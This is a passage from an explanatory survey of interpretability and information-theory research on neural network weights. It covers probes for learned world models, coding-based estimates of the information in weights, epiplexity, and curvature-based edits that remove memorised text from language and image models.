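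The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and it did poorly. They used a program to search for the force law that best fit its predictions. On one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance. On four other samples, the program found four different formulas that were equally meaningless. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

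Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the "inductive bias probe". They train a network briefly on many small, made-up tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, and check how it generalizes from each task to new inputs. If the network has learned the state, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't.

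Networks that had learned to make mostly legal moves in the board game Othello did badly on this test. A transformer trained on millions of games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical positions alike, and it was worse at telling different positions apart. It tended to treat positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. One network trained to draw the board often drew boards with some pieces wrong but the correct set of legal moves.

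The apparent conflict with the exclusive-or experiment, in which a network distinguished between states that share the same next-token prediction, arises because the two tests measure different things. Shai and colleagues tested whether a probe could read the distinction from any of the network's layers, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would rely on the distinction when it learned something new. A probe can find a distinction that the network doesn't rely on for new learning, especially if, as in the exclusive-or network, the distinction has faded by the last layer.

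In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit result came partly from the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, a linear probe could recover positions from the token vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network that doesn't represent positions accurately can't compute distances or forces.

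Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see:

| Positions visible | Size and shape of the ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network represented Kepler's ellipses when it had a long context and Newton's force when it had a short one. The long context also gave better predictions. This makes the failure to find gravitation less surprising. Vafa and colleagues' simulations left out the pull between planets, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a network could predict its path well without the concept of force.

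The reply isn't conclusive, because it relies on linear probes, which can detect quantities that a network doesn't use. Liu and colleagues also gave the sun the same pull in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. That made the force an easier target than in the original experiment, where the masses varied.

### What "structure" has to mean

The claim that weights hold structure cannot be false on its own, because every set of weights carries out some procedure. Testing it requires specifying a particular structure and an alternative that would fit the training data about as well. A memorised table and the circular method give the same answers on the training sums but different answers on new ones, so the unseen sums could show which of them the network had learned. Ellipses and gravitation agree on every simulated orbit, so even perfect orbit predictions could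 not show which of them a network had learned.

Anyone who claims that weights hold learned structure also has to say how widely that structure applies. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 holds a small piece of structure, while the five frequencies provide a method that works for all 12,769 sums. People who disagree about whether a model "really" does arithmetic often disagree about how widely a rule must apply to count as arithmetic.

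Finally, a claim that weights hold a structure should predict what happens when someone alters that structure. The experiments on addition and on arithmetic in language models meet this standard, since removing the supposed mechanism stopped the networks from answering correctly. Most of the work on belief states and orbits doesn't meet it yet, so a probe for beliefs or ellipses could be misleading, like the probe in the opening section that found a physical system's energy.

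Vafa and colleagues also require a network to draw on the structure when it learns a new task from a few examples. This is a sensible test for a model meant to help discover physical laws, but it is too strict as a test of what the weights contain. A network could rely on an ellipse for every prediction it makes and still gain nothing from it when learning to predict forces.

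## How much information training puts into the weights

A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces may also store very different amounts of information, even if they predict orbits equally well. Researchers usually estimate how much information training has put into a set of weights by asking how short a description of the network could be.

### Descriptions in two parts

Suppose someone wants to send a large dataset to a friend. They can send a model first, and then the data compressed with that model:

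total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

A two-part code describes the model first, then the data encoded using that model. With arithmetic coding, the length of the second part is almost exactly the total surprisal of the data under the model. Take a string of a million bits in which 90% are 1s in no particular order. Sending it uncompressed takes a million bits. A model that gives 1 a probability of 0.9 takes only a few bits to describe and cuts the second part to about 469,000 bits. A model that contains the whole string cuts the second part to zero but makes the first part a million bits long. A regularity is worth putting in the model only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

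For a neural network, the first part is the information in the weights, which is much smaller than the weight file. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes even before training, when its weights are random numbers that a short program could regenerate. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues point out in *Requential Coding* (2026) that a network with billions of weights must have a short description if it has trained on only a few examples. Developers can often round each weight to 4 bits with little loss of performance, but the file still grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned.

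### Counting by tolerated noise

An older method measures how precisely each weight has to be set. If a weight can take any value without raising the loss, it doesn't need to be stored. If a weight lies between 0 and 1 and has to be set to within an interval of width 1/8, storing it takes 3 bits. An interval of width 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, because each halving of the interval adds one bit.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, express this as a trade-off. They add noise to the trained weights, which turns them into a probability distribution Q, and look for the noise that minimises

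average loss under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

P is a distribution over weights chosen before anyone sees the data. The KL term is the number of bits needed to describe the noisy weights to someone who knows only P, and its value at the minimum is the information in the weights. The number β sets how much extra loss is acceptable to save one bit. If P and Q are both bell curves, this information depends on the curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Quadrupling the curvature halves the allowable noise and so adds about one bit. Weights in a flat region of the loss therefore hold little information by this measure.

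Achille and Soatto had earlier used noise to study how stored information affects the loss. They split the average training loss into four terms:

- the error that would remain even with full knowledge of the data source;
- plus the information about the source that the weights failed to capture;
- plus the cost of using the captured information badly;
- minus the information memorised about the particular labels in the training set.

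Only the last term is subtracted, so memorising can push the training loss below what full knowledge of the source would allow. The amount to learn about the source is limited, but the memorised term can grow with every new example. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Achille and Soatto penalised networks for storing information. The information needed to fit the images grew in proportion to their number when the labels were random, but levelled off as more images were added when the labels were true.

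The number of bits also depends on the choice of P and of the noise. Achille and colleagues compare this to choosing a unit of measurement, but even with P fixed, two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of bits. For example, a ReLU neuron may have ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the neuron's contribution to the next layer unchanged. If P covers the same wide range for every weight, this removes ten bits in total from the incoming weights, because each tolerates twice as much noise, and adds one bit to the outgoing weight, which tolerates half as much. The network then has nine fewer bits.

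Achille and Soatto avoided this problem by making the noise proportional to the size of each weight. Their measure then includes an arbitrary constant, so it can show whether the information has risen or fallen but can't give a total. In a toy model with a single weight, Achille and colleagues found that the version based on curvature overestimated the mutual information between weights and data by orders of magnitude.

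### Reading the loss curve

Another way to specify the weights is to describe the training that produced them. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network to compress the first batch of data and sends it. Both then train on that batch in the same way, so their networks stay identical, and repeat the process with the next batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and a trained network. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured just before training on it, which is the area under the loss curve.

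This pays for the data as well as the network. To isolate the network, researchers subtract what the same data would have cost with the finished one:

information absorbed ≈ Σ_t (loss on token t when first seen − final loss)

If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, it averages 3 bits, and encoding all the tokens takes 3 million bits. The finished network could compress the same tokens to 2 million bits, so training put about a million bits into the weights. If the loss instead falls from 4 to 2 over the first thousand tokens and then stays there, the final loss is the same, but the estimate is only about a thousand bits. If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero.

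Finzi and colleagues combined this estimate with published measurements of how language models' loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens of text and a model of unlimited size, their formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 0.09 bits per token. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, that would fill 25 billion weights.

The subtraction isn't rigorous. Finzi and colleagues explain that both message lengths are only upper limits, since a more efficient code might be shorter, and the difference between two upper limits needn't be an upper limit. In the example, the shortest code might take 2.9 million bits instead of 3 million for the data and network together, and 1.5 million instead of 2 million for the data given the network. The network would then hold 1.4 million bits, more than the estimated 1 million. The argument also shows only that a short description of the network exists. Recovering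 the network from it might take far longer than training did.

Training settings also affect the estimate. A badly chosen step size can make the loss fall more slowly, which enlarges the area between the loss curve and the final loss even if the network learns nothing extra. Finzi and colleagues therefore search for the settings that make the two-part code shortest.

### The teacher-student code

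A stricter method sends the network without its training data. Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of text usually do about equally well, so the receiver doesn't need the original sample. Qiu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The sender trains a "teacher" network on real data. The sender and the receiver also hold identical copies of an untrained "student".
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Both people use the same random seed, so they get the same list.
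3. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its number.
4. Both people train their student on that batch. The teacher trains on more real data, and they repeat the process.

Sending the number takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is the extra surprisal of the teacher's text under the student. If the teacher gives certain batches a thousand times the probability that the student does, the sender searches through roughly a thousand candidates, and the number takes about ten bits. If the two networks assign the same probabilities, the sender can use the first candidate, however unpredictable its text is. For fair coin tosses, the loss-curve method counts one bit per toss and then subtracts it again, while the teacher-student code uses almost no bits once the student gives heads and tails equal probability.

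The receiver can rebuild the student exactly, so this is a real code with a known running time. Searching through the candidates would usually take far too long, but researchers can calculate the message's length without sending it by training the student directly on the teacher's text and adding up the KL at each step. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Qiu and colleagues tested the code on networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. It used between a hundredth and a tenth as many bits per token as sending the training data would have. Sending the data would have taken more space than the uncompressed weights. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, the code used about one bit per weight.

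Across a hundredfold range of sizes, larger networks also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even though their weight files are bigger. Part of the advantage comes from the extra computation that large networks use, and the researchers think a better code might reduce the number of bits the small networks need too.

Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is usually several times higher than the teacher-student estimate, though both rank similar datasets in much the same order. They show that the loss-curve estimate is roughly the length the teacher-student code would have if the finished network were the teacher from the start. The code is shorter when the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student.

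### Structure and randomness for a limited learner

Finzi and colleagues use the two-part code to define two quantities. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that makes the total number of bits smallest:

- **Epiplexity** is the length of P*. It measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from the data.
- **Time-bounded entropy** is the expected surprisal of the data under P*. It measures what still looks random to that learner.

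A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

The time limit matters because computation can replace stored information. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. Without a time limit, the rules and the training program would completely describe those weights, because running the training again would reproduce them. The weights would then contain almost no information, although having them saves an enormous amount of computation.

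Pseudorandom number generators, which expand a short seed into a long string, are a similar case. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, someone with unlimited time can describe those bits using only the seed and the program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with realistic limits on computing time, a secure generator's output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

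They could prove much less about data with a lot of structure. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they showed that for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. The evidence that real data contain much more comes from measurements that consider only trained neural networks, not all possible programs. In one comparison, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, then small images. The images contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

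### Three automaton rules

Finzi and colleagues also measured the output of cellular automata, the rows of cells mentioned earlier. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which researchers number from 0 to 255. Transformers had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

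| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Very high | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has only moved 48 places, which is easy to learn and takes few bits to describe. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the transformers learned nothing. Under rule 54, which the earlier experiment used, a model can keep improving by learning more of the moving patterns.

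These rules are all deterministic, and each takes only eight bits to state. The differences come from what a limited learner can learn from their output. The models trained on rules 15 and 30 ended with very different losses, but neither had absorbed much information, so a low final loss may only mean that the data were easy to predict.

### Higher loss with more structure

The chess experiment from the section on predictors adds a case where the model with the higher loss had absorbed more. For an ideal predictor, it makes no difference to the total whether the moves or the final board position come first:

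H(moves) + H(board given moves) = H(board) + H(moves given board)

Here H is that predictor's average surprisal. A limited learner can find the position by playing out the moves, but recovering the moves from the position is harder. Finzi and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion tokens. With enough computation, the models trained with the board first had higher loss and higher epiplexity than those trained with the moves first. With little computation, the two groups did not differ, perhaps because the models learned only simple statistics that both orders share. Despite their higher loss, the board-first models were later better at judging which side was ahead.

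Hiding part of the input had a similar effect. Transformers had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30, few enough for them to learn, with up to five of the 32 starting cells hidden. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Epiplexity also rose, because a model had to work out the hidden cells from the part of the answer it had already seen. The training needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which is consistent with a method that tries every possible combination.

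But a higher loss doesn't always come with more structure. In another test, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model all, some or none of the table. Epiplexity was highest when the model saw only some of the table and had to learn both to read it and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence. With no table, prediction was harder, but the model had to learn only to estimate the probabilities.

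The final loss is the height at which the loss curve ends, and the information the network absorbs is roughly the area between the curve and that height. Neither determines the other, so prediction error alone is not enough to establish how much a network stores.

### Repeated data and memorised examples

Epiplexity doesn't distinguish general rules from memorised text. If a novel appears 1,000 times in a dataset, the shortest two-part code stores it once in the model, just as it stores the rules of grammar. A high epiplexity could therefore come from grammar, facts or copies of popular books. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure will help with a particular task.

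The loss-curve estimate works best when a model sees each example once, as in nearly all of Finzi and colleagues' experiments. The loss on a new batch then measures how well the model predicts unseen data. On a second pass through the data, the loss may be low only because the model remembers the batch.

For the random labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate can be far too high when training repeats the data. In a single pass, no label helps to predict another, so the loss never falls and the estimate is zero. But if the network memorises the labels over ten passes, with the loss falling steadily from 3.3 bits per label to zero, the formula gives about 830,000 bits, although the labels contain only 166,000. The formula counts the same labels again in each pass, even though the receiver would already have them after the first.

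The teacher-student code avoids this double counting of the data, but its result also depends on how many times the model sees the data. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of random strings in a single pass and found that it absorbed very little. Morris and colleagues, whose work gave the figure of 3.6 bits per weight, instead repeated the random strings until the models could store no more.

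Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens of text. The training loss kept falling while the code kept growing. They used both numbers to calculate an upper limit on the loss on new text, and this limit rises with the number of bits stored per training token. The limit was lowest after about one pass and then rose, as one would expect if the later passes mostly added memorised detail. However, the code's length can't be used to identify which bits those were.

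The code also never gets shorter, so if a model learns something early in training and later loses it, those bits still count. The total therefore measures what training put in over time, which may be more than the final weights hold. The code describes the student, which learns from text that the teacher generates. If the teacher memorised a rare passage that never appears in that text, the code would leave it out. Finally, someone who has only a finished set of weights would have to train a new student to calculate the code.

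## Whether memorised data and shared structure can be separated in the weights

The teacher-student code can't separate memorised examples from structure that many examples share. If the two kinds of information occupied different parts of the weights, someone could remove a model's memorised text and keep its general abilities. Studies of curvature suggest that this is partly possible.

### Curvature and Fisher information

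Researchers can measure the curvature of the loss along a single weight or along a direction that changes several weights together, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls. If training has reached a minimum, moving a distance d raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × d². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.02 nats if the curvature is 4, and by about 0.0002 nats if it is 0.04.

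The Hessian matrix, which contains the curvature in every direction, is too large to compute for a big network. Researchers often replace it with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the model's predictions change:

KL(old predictions ‖ new predictions) ≈ ½ × δᵀFδ

Here δ is the change in the weights. For cross-entropy loss, F equals a standard approximation to the Hessian, as *Under the Influence* (2026) explains. F depends only on the model's own predictions, so computing it requires sample inputs but no correct answers. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, which researchers can rank from most to least curved.

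### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on an individual memorised example is unusually sharp, so a small change to the right weights makes it jump. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that when the loss is averaged across a whole dataset, memorised content lies in the directions in weight space where the loss curves least.

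The Fisher matrix for a dataset is the average of the matrices for its examples. Suppose a model uses a shared mechanism for all 1,000 examples in a dataset, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average is also 1. Suppose the model has also memorised one example in a direction that has a curvature of 100 for that example and no effect on the other 999. The average curvature in that direction is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The memorised direction is therefore a hundred times sharper than the shared one for the memorised example, but ten times flatter on average.

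This argument holds only if different memorised examples use different directions. If 20 of them used the same direction, it would have an average curvature of 2 and rank above the shared mechanism.

### Removing the flat directions from a language model

Merullo and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. Even one table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries. They therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces that matrix with two tables of a million entries each. The procedure has four steps:

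1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each table of weights, record the activations coming in and the error signals at the output, using target tokens drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. Find the main patterns v_j in the activations and the main patterns u_i in the error signals. Each pair of patterns defines one component of the table. Its curvature is roughly λ_i × μ_j, where μ_j is the strength of the input pattern and λ_i the strength of the error pattern.
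3. Write the table as a weighted sum of these components.
4. Keep the most curved components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

A component ranks low if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if changing its output has little effect on the predictions. The researchers edited only three of the model's 32 layers, which they chose by testing edits on known memorised passages. The method therefore did use some examples of the text it was meant to remove.

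They tested the edit on other training passages, which the original model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and on 512 historical quotations they had not used to choose the settings. They also compared it with two other methods. Balanced Subnet takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The singular-value method keeps the strongest components of a weight table and uses no text to find them.

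| Version of the model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flat directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weak singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Removing flat directions suppressed quotations that the researchers had not targeted, which Balanced Subnet mostly failed to do. But the singular-value method worked about as well, so this comparison isn't strong evidence for using curvature in particular. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with 1 billion weights, where 28% of the quotations remained, compared with 40% under the singular-value method.

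The rise in perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 adds about 0.26 bits of surprisal per token, so the removed components also helped to predict ordinary text. Exact recitation is very sensitive to this kind of damage. If each token had a 7% chance of being wrong, only about 3% of 48-token passages would survive. At the same error rate, more than half of the quotations would survive, because the model had to produce only their last eight tokens. Only 16% survived, which suggests that the edit did more than slightly reduce general accuracy.

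Some memorised text remained. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then returned to the original wording. It also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. When the researchers varied where the prompt began or ended within a memorised passage, the longest exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens on average. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect further training could bring some back, as it did for the supposedly unlearned facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

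### Facts and arithmetic in the middle

The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

After the model was edited, its accuracy on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA fell from 78% to 65% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76% to 72% when it could read a relevant article. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

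The apparent gains in logic may not reflect better reasoning. The score on a set of true-or-false expressions rose from 76% to 81%. Merullo and colleagues present one example as an improvement in reasoning, but in it the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, just as the original did. It gets the right final answer only because it then combines this result with "and" instead of "or".

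The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, the least common type of fact tested, fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The researchers ranked the types by frequency only roughly, using data from an earlier model. The edit also tended to do more harm to tasks that activated the flat directions more strongly.

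Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums or may calculate with narrowly used directions. The second explanation would fit the many narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a flat direction could also hold a precise and sophisticated method that the model rarely needs for ordinary text. Average curvature depends on how widely and how strongly the model uses a direction across the sample text, so a general rule that it needs for only a few texts can look much like memorised data.

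### Images with known memorised content

Researchers can control what an image classifier memorises by giving some images wrong labels, as in the random-label experiment. Merullo and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on it. They then removed the flat directions from the model's first and last layers.

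The curvature method cut the share of mislabelled training images that the network gave their wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave their true labels from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network therefore still contained much of what it needed to recognise these images, even though it had learned to give them wrong labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, nearly halfway to the 77.2% that the same kind of network reached when trained without wrong labels. The singular-value method raised it to only 67.8%, so curvature has a clearer advantage here than in the 7-billion-weight language model.

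Memorised data and shared structure were usually more separate in networks trained with more weight decay. Similarly, in the addition network, weight decay removed the memorised answers once a general procedure had formed.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studied when separation works. They added 500 images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 training photographs, gave each a random label, and trained a network until it classified every image correctly. The network was small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher matrix without K-FAC. They then kept only the most curved directions in one layer at a time.

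In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on photographs, including new ones, but accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network still remembered some of them. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the researchers restored directions, so they could not remove one and keep the other. Merullo and colleagues did separate memorised data from shared structure in the last layer they edited, so the layers where this works seem to vary with the network and with what it has memorised.

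In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues changed 10% of the photographs' labels instead of adding noise images. They could separate memorised labels from general knowledge across the whole network if they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs. When they included the mislabelled ones, they could no longer separate the two across the whole network, although some separation remained in individual layers. Cleanly removing the wrong labels from the whole network therefore required knowing in advance which labels were wrong.

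The noise images contributed mainly to the flat directions, as the theory predicts. But the mislabelled photographs contributed to curved and flat directions in the same proportion as the correctly labelled ones. A mislabelled photograph of a frog still looks like a frog, so the network probably processes it in much the same way as other photographs of frogs.

Noise images also shared directions with one another. Removing the nine directions that mattered most to a single noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 76%, but reduced accuracy on new photographs only from 84.3% to 83.4%. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which each memorised example has a direction of its own.

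### Recovering a lost ability

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small transformer to continue sequences of number pairs. In each sequence, a hidden rule determined the second number of every pair from the first. When training used only a few rules, the transformer first learned to work out new rules from the examples in its context. With more training, it memorised those few rules and got worse at new ones.

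Removing flat directions from the second layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, made the transformer better at new rules and worse at the memorised ones. The edit closed about half the gap between the final transformer and its best earlier version. The final weights therefore still held some of the general ability, but the memorised rules had been interfering with it. The same edit to any other part of the transformer hurt performance on both kinds of rule.

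### Weak regularities look like noise

Bernstein and colleagues used a simple linear model to work out when removing flat directions helps. Each of its n training examples has r useful features and d random numbers that act as a barcode. The barcode identifies the example but has nothing to do with the right answer. If some training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode part after training lowers the squared error on new examples by

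label noise × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode numbers, the reduction is 100/889, or about 11% of the label noise.

In a real network, nobody can tell in advance which features are barcodes, so the edit has to choose what to remove based on how much each feature varies. In the linear model, each barcode number has a variance of 1, and with the numbers above, a useful feature needs a variance of more than about 1.3 to be distinguishable from the barcodes. Useful features with less variance mix with the barcodes, so removing the flat directions also removes real information. If few of the labels are wrong, it is best to remove nothing.

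This could explain why recall of rare facts fell so much in OLMo-2, since a rare fact is a real regularity that appears in little data. However, a linear model is a very simplified picture of a language model.

Flat directions can also hold new skills. *CurvDelta* (2026) describes a method that restricts further training to directions that are flat for a model's existing abilities. In tests on mathematical reasoning and code generation, the method balanced learning new skills with keeping old ones better than the methods it was compared with. Flatness therefore depends on the data used to measure it, and a flat direction does not necessarily hold memorised text.

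The evidence fits a graded spectrum better than two separate stores. An edit to the weights can remove most recitation of memorised text while keeping most logical reasoning, but facts and arithmetic fall between the two, with no obvious boundary on either side. We would expect this if networks can store arbitrary facts as a kind of map, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, because such facts are both memorised and usable in new inferences.

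### Needed for recall, but stored elsewhere

Researchers use these edits to infer what a part of the weights stores from what the network can no longer do without it. This inference can fail because removing that part may stop the network from using information stored elsewhere.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested whether particular layers store memorised labels. They trained image classifiers with 10% wrong labels, then reset one layer at a time to its untrained values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not been trained on those images since being reset. Those layers may have been needed to produce the wrong labels, but the information about which label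 went with which image must have been in the rest of the network.

Language models also use shared structure to recite memorised text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained two copies of a Pythia model on almost the same data, adding certain passages for only one of them. The copy that had never seen the passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorised.

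For the remaining tokens, they transferred activations from the copy that had memorised the passages into the other copy. This could make the second copy produce the next memorised token, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second copy's own weights did that layer's computation. In a few early layers, only about 30% did, which suggests that these layers hold more of the memorised information. An edit that damages the shared structure could therefore stop the model reciting a passage without removing the stored text.

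### Looking for passages in particular neurons

Other researchers have tried to find the exact weights that hold a passage. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) first tested five search methods on text whose location they knew, because they had trained only a small, random set of weights to memorise it. All five showed some ability to find those weights. The researchers then used the methods on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method chose in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 58% of the target tokens on average, but it also damaged other memorised passages. Those neurons evidently helped the model recall several passages.

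In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller model with 125 million weights. Memorisation was spread over many parts of the model, but one of the attention heads in an early layer stood out. It attended mainly to rare, distinctive words. When the researchers changed one such word in the prompt, "email", the model no longer reproduced 45 of the 50 tokens it had recited before. The head may therefore help the model recognise a passage without storing its text.

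Studies disagree about which layers matter for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the evidence for early layers with an experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation. For facts, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) cites different studies that point to lower, middle and final layers. If recalling a passage takes several steps, interrupting any of them could stop the recitation, so the studies may have found different steps in the same process.

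Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report the most precise removal of memorised text so far in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They calculated how much each weight had helped the model to learn particular passages. In Pythia-1B, setting at most about 0.002% of the weights to zero stopped the model from reciting any of the studied passages exactly, and raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, had changed most during memorisation, but they were not the best place to remove it, because zeroing weights there damaged the whole model along with the recitations.

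In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head stopped the recitations. One head could perhaps store the few dozen passages in this test. But Eichin and colleagues describe a shared recall mechanism that forms in an early attention head, and disabling such a mechanism would also stop the recitations.

The assumption that memorised examples use directions of their own fits the rarely repeated passages in their study better than the frequently repeated ones. For memorised passages that appeared at most five times in the training data, updates from other text were on average almost at right angles to the directions that mattered for the passage, so they did little to erase it. For passages that appeared more often, updates from other text moved the weights in a direction that weakened memorisation, and the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. However, Huang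 and colleagues caution that many apparently rare memorised texts are variants of common ones or follow patterns that a model can complete without memorising the text.

### Keeping memories separate from the start

Training can also be designed to store memorised examples in separate neurons. Maini and colleagues gave each training image a few neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image, alongside general neurons that were always active. After training on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. The network then gave 3% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, down from 99%, and lost only a little accuracy on the correctly labelled training images. The correctly labelled images it now got wrong were mostly unusual or ambiguous, so the image-specific neurons had stored some rare but correctly labelled images along with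 the errors.

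## What high perplexity says about a model

A classifier gets rare and mislabelled images wrong unless it memorises them, and language models likewise predict some texts much worse than others. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so what people sometimes call a "high-perplexity region" of a model is a set of contexts in which it predicts badly or spreads its probability widely. The term can be misread as meaning a poorly trained part of the weights, but the weights that process those contexts may also process many that the model predicts well. Connecting the contexts with particular weights requires altering the weights and checking which predictions change.

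### A coin and an unknown fact

Expected loss has two parts, which Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, write out for a single token:

expected loss = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

P* is the true distribution of the next token in this context, and P is the model's prediction. H(P*) is the source's entropy, the surprise that would remain even for a perfect model. The KL term is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Researchers call H(P*) aleatoric or irreducible uncertainty, and the KL term epistemic or reducible uncertainty.

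*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives a fair coin toss as an example of irreducible uncertainty, since no further data or context would improve on a prediction of one half. A model might also give each answer a probability of one half when asked about a yes-or-no fact it never learned, such as whether a certain village has a railway station.

| | Source's entropy | Model's divergence | Expected loss |
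|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unknown fact | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the fact, P* gives the true answer a probability of 1, so the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. In both cases, the perplexity is 2 and the entropy of the model's own prediction is 1 bit, so neither can distinguish them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also states that, for language models in general, a token's entropy or likelihood can't by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

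A few more training examples would bring the loss on the fact close to zero but leave the loss on the coin flip at 1 bit.

Nobody knows P* for real text, because most long contexts occur only once and researchers can't count what usually follows them. What counts as reducible also depends on the learner's computing power, as with pseudorandom strings.

### Causes of high perplexity

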